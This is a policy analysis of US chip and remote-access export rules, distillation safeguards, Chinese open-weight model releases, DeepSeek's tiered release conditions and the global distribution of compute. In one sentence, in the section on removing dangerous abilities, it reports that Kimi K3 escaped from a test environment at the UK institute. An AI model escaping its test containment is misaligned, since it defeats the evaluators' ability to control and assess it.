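These terms do not show how many H20s or H200s Chinese developers have received, which matters more than the policy. Moonshot seems not to have received enough. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July 2026, half a year after the H200 rule, the company suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its compute. Nine days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relayed a report that Moonshot was looking for more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out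 of China, to train a much larger successor. A company short of chips has to divide them between serving customers and training the next model.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The official aim of the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs an export license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries.

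The rule covers data-center operators because a change in how they use the chips counts as a transfer. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks and wants to rent 1,000 of them to Moonshot in 2027. The operator would need American permission first, even though the chips would stay on their racks, according to a summary in the National Law Review (2026).

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, so a Singaporean start-up could not rent 2,000 H100s to train a model for a parent company in Hangzhou. Sellers are supposed to find out who owns a data center's customers, and if the data center refuses to provide the information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The rule has a narrow exclusion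 for recommendation systems like those online shops use. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) specifies that these must be non-generative, so the exclusion doesn't help developers of language models.

AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, finds that the text leaves open whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data center together. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same operator, each is well below the threshold, but together they use 16 million TPP. Counting them together would cover many small customers who don't train large models.

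Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to obtain an export license. AnJie Broad stresses that a pending application is not enough. On December 1, BIS issued guidance that confirmed the date for some existing operators and promised case-by-case review, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A few days earlier, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer had warned in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that the rule left it uncertain which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. An operator that signs its first large Chinese customer in December gets no such period, because the new use itself requires permission.

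Lawyers have also questioned whether BIS has the power to restrict remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now says its earlier rules already restricted some remote access, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A foreign operator might win that argument in court and still prefer to comply, because continuing without an export license risks its access to future American chips. Losing that access would probably hurt its business more than losing a few Chinese customers.

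### What 750 chips can train

Assume that the 750 or so H100s that the threshold allows run at 40 percent of their peak speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

750 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Repeating one in 100 days would take about 5,800 H100s, nearly eight times the threshold of 750. With 750 H100s, it would take more than two years.

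By the rule of thumb given earlier, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP can train a model with about 29 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Such a model would be slightly smaller than the largest Olmo 3, which is useful but far from the frontier. The allowance is also modest for serving customers. Kimi K3 needs about 35 H100s to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters, so 750 H100s can hold 21 copies.

The threshold limits how much compute a customer can use at one time, but not for how long. A developer who rented 740 H100s for a year could accumulate about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the compute used in the largest known Chinese run, without anyone needing an export license under this provision. The rule would therefore make large runs very slow before it made them impossible, and a year is a long time when Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months.

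Renting 740 chips from each of eight operators would restore the total, but a single large training run needs the chips to exchange results constantly. The rule treats data centers as one if a network connects them and they can share work and copy data as a unified whole. Eight sites linked closely enough to train one model would arguably count as one data center. A developer could still use separate sites for smaller experiments and for answering users' requests.

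### The delays reported in November 2026

On November 26, a week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two of the best-known developers of Chinese open-weight models. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Later articles, including VOA's, repeat the Reuters account without independently confirming it.

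Two of these people said Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, in November. One of them said safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. That person said the company still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule probably did not cause the missed November date. A model due that month must have been in training long before, and data centers already serving Chinese companies could continue until February. The rule could still have caused the delay if operators pulled out early, and some suppliers did react at once. The Business Times cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It also cites a report in The Information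 that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. These reports make a delay in 2027 more plausible but do little to explain the one that had already happened.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the six-month interval between releases could stretch to 12 months or longer if the company lost all its overseas compute, and estimated that K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027. That would be about six months later than the January release the old schedule implied. But some of that delay might have happened regardless of export rules, because Moonshot already planned in July to make K4 much larger than K3, and larger models take longer to train.

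Insiders may be the only people who know these schedules, but they may also have motives for blaming the rule. A company that expects to miss a date would rather blame Washington than its own engineers, and an employee who thinks the rule is harmful has a reason to stress that harm. For now, their account is best treated as a forecast by informed people.

While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on November 23, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, the second step of the chain fails, because a developer with less compute will have built a model as good as a much larger one. If they don't, GLM-5.4 is a stopgap, and counting releases would hide the delay.

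### Lost compute and blocked distillation

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining, the next-word prediction described earlier, takes a great deal of compute running without interruption. In post-training, developers refine the model with a much smaller set of examples and exercises so that it follows instructions, writes working code or reasons through a problem. They use distillation mostly in this second stage, because a stronger model's answers make very good examples.

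Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the same distinction to VOA. He expects defenses against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. He expects limits on remote access to have a major effect on the pretraining of flagship models.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If each exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the exchanges total 200 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the 30 trillion assumed earlier for pretraining a large Qwen model. That is too little text to pretrain a flagship model, but a lot for post-training.

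Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance, crediting changes to the model's architecture. There is some outside evidence that distillation is common. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) mentions a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, which concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of American ones. The investigation does not show how much distillation helped, or how much any company loses when a rival blocks it.

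If blocked distillation is the main cause of the delays, repealing the November rule would not bring GLM-5.5 forward, because private companies put the safeguards in place to protect their own products. The safeguards may also be easier to get around than the chip rules, since a developer can switch to another company's model if it is nearly as good and has weaker safeguards. According to Reuters' source, Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

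The two causes also aggravate each other. A developer who can't copy a stronger model's solution to a programming problem can have its own model attempt the problem hundreds of times and train on the attempts that work, but this takes chips. Blocking distillation therefore increases a developer's need for compute just as the rule reduces the supply. A six-month delay then couldn't be neatly divided into, say, four months for one cause and two for the other, because each would have done less harm alone. However, much of this extra work could run on clusters below the threshold, which limits the damage.

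### Huawei's chips and European data centers

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, although Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Ascend systems and the software to run them. Moonshot is further behind and only plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The Reuters source said that the compute available in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad.

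Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for Ascend and attributes much of the uncertainty to whether the systems can run reliably for long periods. In a typical large run, one failed chip stops all the others, and the developer must restart from the last saved checkpoint. In a hypothetical cluster of 6,000 chips that each fail once every five years on average, some chip will fail about every seven hours. If each failure wastes half an hour, the run loses about 6 percent of its time. If each chip fails once a year instead, failures come every hour and a half and the run loses a quarter of its time. Developers whose chips have the same rated speed can therefore train quite different models if one group's chips fail more often.

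US rules also restrict the Chinese chips that developers could use instead. Controls on high-bandwidth memory limit the memory available for these chips. The November rule removed some of the ways a foreign factory could show that a chip was not meant for data centers, which made it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That warning probably discourages data centers in third countries more than it does companies in China.

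Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, and Chinese developers who have already adapted to domestic hardware to be ahead of those who have not. He also thinks the shift to domestic hardware could make China's AI industry less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

European capacity is a weaker substitute than it might seem, because the remote-access rule applies worldwide. Reuters' sources say that Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent there, which makes some sense because sellers can ship advanced chips to most of Europe without the export licenses they now need for Malaysia or Indonesia. But an operator in Finland needs the same permission as one in Johor to rent Moonshot more than 750 H100s' worth of US-controlled chips. Europe could fill the shortfall only if BIS granted export licenses freely, if Moonshot spread smaller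 contracts over unconnected sites and gave up on using them for one large run, or if an operator broke the rule and risked its future chip supply. BIS has said only that it will decide case by case, so the first decisions, due by February 17, will be better evidence of how freely it grants licenses than the text of the rule.

### Telling the two causes apart

The best chance of isolating the rule's effect is to compare developers that rent different amounts of computing abroad. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have worked with Ascend chips, are the natural comparison. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are all on Anthropic's list of suspected distillers, so a difference between Z.ai and the other two would be hard to attribute to distillation.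 DeepSeek is a less certain case because those three names are only examples from the list, and it may or may not be on it.

| Evidence | If lost compute is the main cause | If blocked distillation is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time between flagships | Grows more at Moonshot and Alibaba than at Z.ai and DeepSeek | Grows by similar amounts at developers who distilled, whatever their hardware |
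| When delays begin | Mostly after February 17, 2027 | Before November 19, 2026 |
| Compute in the largest new runs | Stays near 2 × 10^25 FLOP or falls among developers who rent abroad | Keeps growing |
| Smaller updates to existing models | Continue on schedule | Slow down first |

Release dates alone are weak evidence. A K4 release in January or February 2027 would be evidence against any large effect on Moonshot. A July release would be consistent with either cause, or with an ambitious project that ran late. An estimate of the training run's size would help narrow down the cause if it were in FLOP rather than parameters.

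The comparison between the two groups uses difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interval between flagship models goes from six months to eleven at Moonshot and Alibaba and from six to eight at Z.ai and DeepSeek. The estimated effect of the rule is (11 − 6) − (8 − 6), or three months. The true effect could be larger, because Moonshot would compete with Z.ai and DeepSeek for any Ascend chips it bought, which would slow the comparison group too. With only four companies, a single failed training run could also produce a three-month gap.

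BIS's decisions on export licenses are a second check on whether the rule explains K4's timing. If BIS approves most of the data centers that serve Moonshot and K4 still arrives in the summer, the rule is a poor explanation, except for the effect of deals that suppliers cancelled in the meantime. The strongest evidence for the rule would be if GLM-5.5 appeared early in 2027, after a large run on Ascend chips, while K4 was delayed because Moonshot could no longer rent the compute it needed.

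## Whether permissively licensed frontier models are becoming fewer, and why

The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are a poor guide to whether developers will keep publishing their best weights, because a delayed model can still be released openly. Several companies have stopped publishing theirs or have reserved the right to stop. Nobody can know before the end of 2027 whether developers will release fewer frontier models under permissive licenses that year than in 2026. But releases since mid-2025 provide a rough baseline, and they show that some companies stopped publishing their best models well before Beijing proposed controls on weights.

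### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether a model counts as frontier depends on how far it lags behind the best closed models, and recent estimates of that lag range from about two months to nine. Estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, fall near both ends of that range. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator, put it about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI also noted that DeepSeek's own test results would put it level with models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that uses scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, gives a lag of 2.2 months.

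The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests that developers cannot see. On PUMaC 2024, a published mathematics competition, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A test on which every strong model gets a nearly perfect score can't reveal a gap between them, and developers may have trained their models on published questions, deliberately or not.

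CAISI combines its tests with a method borrowed from school examinations, item response theory. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, assuming that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On the scale CAISI reports, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). It should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

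Epoch AI measures such a gap in months. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Epoch repeatedly resamples its test data and counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamplings. The average lag from January 1 to May 28, 2026 was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found an average of three months.

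The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones depends as much on which closed model's release date is used as on the statistics. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly more than GPT-5's 150.0. The first closed model to score higher than K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025. K2.6 was therefore about eight months behind if the lag is counted from GPT-5's release (256 days), or five months if it is counted from Gemini 3 Pro's (153 days).

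Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the release of a closed model with a matching score and the release of the open model's weights. He uses a fixed version of the Progress Index because Artificial Analysis changes its main index often. Most open-weight models came out two to six months behind. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3 the comparison between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 gave 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27, which is 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. Counting to the announcement instead would probably have given 84 days.

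Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones can be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score has often had a lucky run. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so luck tends to make closed models appear to reach a score earlier than they should, which exaggerates the lag. Epoch thinks its own estimate is too low, because open models do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best work.

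The lag also varies by skill. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). It did much worse at computer attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the open models' lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, and at about seven on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

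The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* took Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and added time for the possible effect of tighter limits on distillation, without giving a calculation. The article also reported that in November the best closed model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' main index and the best Chinese model, K3.1 Pro, scored 47. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had reported 60 for the best closed model and 54 for the best open models. The gap seems to have tripled, from 6 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had meanwhile added tests on which Chinese models do worse. On Raschka's fixed scale, K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than K3.

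### The count since mid-2025

All these estimates for recent models are under twelve months, so the choice among them makes almost no difference to a count that uses the twelve-month cutoff proposed earlier. The count is much more sensitive with a six-month cutoff. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.1 missed that cutoff in April 2026 by 0.06 points, far less than the margin of error.

The table lists flagship releases from developers that publish weights or used to. For models released up to April 20, 2026, the license terms are Epoch's labels and the last column uses Epoch's scores. For later models, the last column uses the estimates above.

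| Release | Model | Developer | Weights | Within six months of the closed frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | Public, unrestricted | Yes |
| August 5, 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Public, unrestricted | No |
| September 24, 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Not public | – |
| November 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Public, restricted | No |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Public, unrestricted | No |
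| December 22, 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | Public, unrestricted | No |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Public, unrestricted | Yes |
| February 11, 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | Public, unrestricted | No |
| April 8, 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta | Not public | – |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Public, unrestricted | Yes |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Public | Two months or eight |
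| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Public, MIT license | Yes (3.4 months) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Public | Yes (95 days) |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Public | Borderline on cyber tests |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Public | Yes (64 days) |
| November 16, 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Not public | – |

Eight of the 2026 models have public weights, and all eight pass the twelve-month cutoff. At least four are permissive, counting GLM-5.2 and those Epoch labels "unrestricted". The other four may be too, depending on their model licenses. These counts are minimums for 2026 because the table covers only flagships. MiniMax also launched a new flagship, M4, in early December.

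The classification of borderline licenses can also change the count. Moonshot released both K2 Thinking and K2.5 under a modified MIT license that requires the largest businesses to display the model's name, but Epoch labels K2 Thinking restricted and K2.5 unrestricted. Unless the 2026 and 2027 counts treat such terms the same way, a difference in labeling will look like a change in licensing policy.

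Open models have come out at about the same rate since China announced its draft rule on October 16. Seven of the eight came out in the 41 weeks before that date and one in the seven weeks after, when the earlier rate would have produced 1.2. These numbers are too small to rule out a considerable change in either direction. Artificial Analysis ranks DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash level with K3.1 Pro at the top of its list of open-weight models, and the 1017 in the DeepSeek version's name suggests it was updated on October 17, the day after the announcement.

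All eight releases come from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If one of them stopped publishing its best models, the 2027 count could fall below the 2026 count even without a wider trend.

### Safety conditions at DeepSeek

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek set conditions for its future releases. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will judge each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It will test candidates for open release without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights won't have those filters.

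A model's level in each area depends on what others have already released. Inc. Russia gives the definitions:

- L1: weaker than the best open models. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its ordinary checks.
- L2: as good as the best open models or better, but behind the leading closed ones. DeepSeek needs a further risk analysis and its ethics committee's approval, and may release the model in stages.
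- L3: as good as the leading closed models or better in at least one of the areas. DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety, or else delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

Approval to offer a model online does not cover releasing its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not closed any particular model. Still, the company has retreated from its position in July, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that even its strongest models would be open, according to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* in the Russian newspaper АиФ.

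The L3 condition probably won't apply to many models soon, at least for cyberattacks. The best open model is six or seven months behind the closed ones on cyberattack tests, so DeepSeek would have to pass every open competitor and then make up that gap. The L2 condition is more likely to matter. If Moonshot and Z.ai keep publishing stronger models, a new DeepSeek model can fall back into L1. If they stop, the best open model stays where it was, and more of DeepSeek's models land in L2 and need special approval, which would make DeepSeek more likely to stop publishing its models openly too.

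The policy came seven weeks after Announcement 48, but its form suggests that safety was the main motive. It includes tests of manipulation and loss of control, which a company would not need just to comply with China's draft. The policy and the draft overlap on cyberattacks, since the draft would ban exports of AI built for certain kinds of attack. A documented margin of safety would therefore help DeepSeek if the ministry questioned a release.

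### Removing dangerous abilities before release

Other Chinese companies have kept publishing weights but made the models worse at hacking. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had done much the same with K3.1 Pro. Alibaba's newest models also had weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones. In August, Z.ai had instead reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

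Counting permissive models misses this kind of change. K3.1 Pro is as open as K3 and more capable overall, but a company that wants to test its own defenses may find it less useful. Running K3.1 Pro on the tests used on K3 in July would measure the loss. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. If K3.1 Pro does better on general tests but worse on ExploitBench, the removal worked.

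Bloomberg links the change to the draft export ban on AI that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft is a plausible cause, but so are earlier events. K3 escaped from a test environment at the UK institute during the summer, and in October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. In July, Shen (2026) quoted Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought Beijing might decide that open models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos were too dangerous to release. The companies may have acted partly to prevent such a decision.

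Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped the releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because running the best models takes expensive hardware and the state watches its networks closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt a crackdown.

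### Alibaba's and Meta's commercial reasons

Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max seems at first to be the clearest case of an export control leading a company to withhold a model. Alibaba released the model a month after Announcement 48 and offered it only as a service, which the draft does not cover. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, so Alibaba would need an export license to publish the weights once the draft takes effect. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported that smaller open versions would follow. In early December, TechNode reported on one of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth as many as the flagship.

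But Alibaba was already keeping its flagship models closed before Announcement 48. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) traces the pattern to Qwen3-Max in September 2025, thirteen months earlier. The Qwen flagships that followed, up to the article's publication in April 2026, were also closed, as were newer versions of Alibaba's video model WAN, starting with 2.5. Alibaba said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". It had set a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, and customers have less reason to rent its best model from Alibaba if they can run it elsewhere.

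Qwen3.8-Max, the predecessor of Qwen4-Max, complicates this account. It is apparently the model that ChinaTalk lists as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, and Alibaba usually gives names of that form to models whose weights it publishes. If Alibaba did publish those weights, it had gone back to opening its flagship before the announcement, and closing Qwen4-Max a month after the announcement would be much better evidence that the draft had an effect.

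Meta also closed its best models, for reasons that seem unrelated to export rules. It released Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026, two months before the US order on Anthropic's models and six months before China's draft. The change hardly affects the number of permissively licensed frontier models, because Meta's earlier Llama models carried restrictive licenses, but it removed the best-known American alternative for users who could accept those restrictions.

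Chip controls may push some companies toward open release. Webster counts limited access to chips among the reasons for it. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware and brings the developer attention, investors and talent. If chip scarcity encourages openness, looser controls could lead some Chinese developers to keep more of their models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, closed its flagships first, which fits this explanation. Moonshot had to suspend subscriptions for lack of compute and still published K3's weights.

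### American limits and American releases

In the summer of 2026, some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) credits a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association with defeating the idea. The administration's voluntary safety review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight models.

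MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he would review them like closed ones and forbid those that fail. Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so forbidding a model would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers, all of which US law can reach. He is probably right about ordinary businesses, but less so about determined attackers, who need only one copy.

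Such a limit would make publishing less worthwhile for Chinese companies, though it would not directly prevent it. American developers are a large part of the audience these companies hope to win with open models. If those developers could no longer use the weights, a company in Moonshot's position would get less attention in return for giving up exclusive control. No such limit is in force, so it can't explain any release in the table, but the threat of one could influence decisions about 2027.

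American companies have meanwhile published more models of their own. Amazon's Ergo, at 175 days behind, just meets the six-month cutoff. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small ranks directly below K3.1 Pro, V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 in Artificial Analysis' ranking of open-weight models. The smaller Inkling 2 Mini scored the same as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B in November, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta said in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but Google had published no new generation of its open Gemma models since April.

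These releases could keep the worldwide count steady if Chinese developers withdrew, though the best of them trails the best Chinese models. Only those with permissive licenses count toward the projection.

### Separating the controls from the other causes

The clearest evidence would be the cluster of models just under two trillion parameters described earlier. Suppose Chinese developers publish eight models between one and three trillion parameters in 2027, and that without the rule every size in that range would be equally likely. Each model would have a one in ten chance of falling between 1.8 and 2 trillion, and the chance of three or more falling there would be about 4 percent. Three would be fairly strong evidence, provided American models didn't cluster at the same size for technical reasons.

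The size test gives companies no reason to shrink models they offer only as a service, so those models are a useful comparison. If companies' published models cluster below the threshold while their service-only models are well above it, the license requirement is the most likely cause. Qwen4-Max is a service-only model well above the threshold, but Alibaba kept it at the same 2.4 trillion parameters as its predecessor, so its size alone doesn't show that Alibaba was responding to the requirement.

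A break in releases after October 16, 2026 would also point to the draft as a cause, but only if the break appeared among the developers and models the draft covers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai would publish fewer large models, while their small models and the large models of Amazon or Thinking Machines would continue as before. If developers were instead worried about safety, they would close models with dangerous abilities, whatever the model's size or the developer's nationality. If their motives were commercial, the most profitable models would close first, probably starting at companies with cloud businesses to protect. American developers are an imperfect comparison group, though, because they may publish more to replace the Chinese models that disappear.

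Refused export licenses would be direct evidence, but there can be none until the catalogue is final, and the ministry may not publish them afterwards. The outward signs would be a company cancelling an announced open release, or supplying weights to customers in China but not abroad. Safety and commercial motives would normally lead a company to withhold the weights from both. Comparing what customers in China and abroad receive would also help explain the weakened cyber abilities. A company worried about misuse would weaken them at home too, while one worried only about the export ban could keep a stronger version for Chinese customers.

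The projection is easier to refute than these explanations. It fails if developers release at least as many permissive frontier models in 2027 as in 2026, using the same cutoff and the same treatment of borderline licenses. Based on the table, a 2027 total of three or fewer would confirm the projection, and eight or more would come close to refuting it, though the table omits smaller releases that could affect the comparison. If the total is between four and seven, the result depends on the license terms of the four models not yet classified.

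A fall in the number of permissively licensed frontier models could still come from the compute shortage instead of a change in licensing. Suppose a company released four frontier models in 2026, three of them under permissive licenses, then released only two in 2027, both permissively licensed. The number would fall from three to two, as projected, while the share rose from 75 to 100 percent. The company would not have become less willing to share its work.

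## How chip licensing divides computing power between countries

Even a model under an MIT license needs chips to run on, and a few countries have most of them. The second projection is that the share of the world's AI compute located outside the ten best-supplied countries will shrink between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. American export licensing could contribute, because sellers need permission to ship the best chips to some countries but not others, and waiting for permission slows the affected countries. But the five countries that Washington added to the licensing list in November 2026 are mostly busy data-center markets rather than the poorest countries. The new rule also treats an American company in Malaysia better than a Malaysian one.

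### Location, ownership and chip design

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, judge a country's control over compute by whether the chips are on its territory, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies designed them.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025) compiled public reports on about 500 AI supercomputers. In early 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of their total performance and China about 15 percent. The remaining 10 percent includes eight of the ten best-supplied countries, so the share outside the top ten was probably a few percent at most. The sample covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, so the true share could be quite different. Because the starting share is so small, a couple of large clusters in a country outside the top ten could refute the projection.

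The earlier estimate that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the compute used for frontier development is about ownership, and it matches these location figures only by coincidence.

American companies' dominance is greatest in chip design. National AI programs outside the United States and China run on Nvidia hardware, and even China can't yet make enough AI chips to meet its own demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts the supply of Chinese AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. Because of this reliance on American chips, American license requirements matter even in countries with no American data centers.

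Malaysia's share of computing power depends heavily on how it is measured. The country has more than half of the data-center capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries that includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to the research firm DC Byte, cited in The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*. But people in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of operating capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Much of the computing power located in Malaysia is therefore foreign-owned, based on American designs and used to serve China.

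### How licensing rations chips

When chips are scarce, a manufacturer refused an export license sells them to another buyer, often in a country to which it can export without a license. The price gap between restricted and unrestricted markets shows how much a control limits supply. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that sells for about $600,000 internationally sold for $2.8 million in China.

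The effect of a quota on chip exports depends on how the quota changes over time. The January 2026 rule for China allows shipments of up to half of what American customers buy, so the limit rises whenever American purchases do. A fixed quota becomes tighter every year in a growing market.

Licensing delays cost data center operators money even if officials approve every application. Operators keep paying for the building, the loan and the electricity contract while they wait, and newer chips reduce what the delayed ones can earn.

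Uncertainty about the outcome can stop a project before anyone applies. Suppose a lender would earn $40 million more on a data-center loan than on a safe one, but would lose $200 million if BIS refused the license and the building stood empty. If p is the chance of refusal, the loan is worth making only when:

(1 − p) × 40 > p × 200

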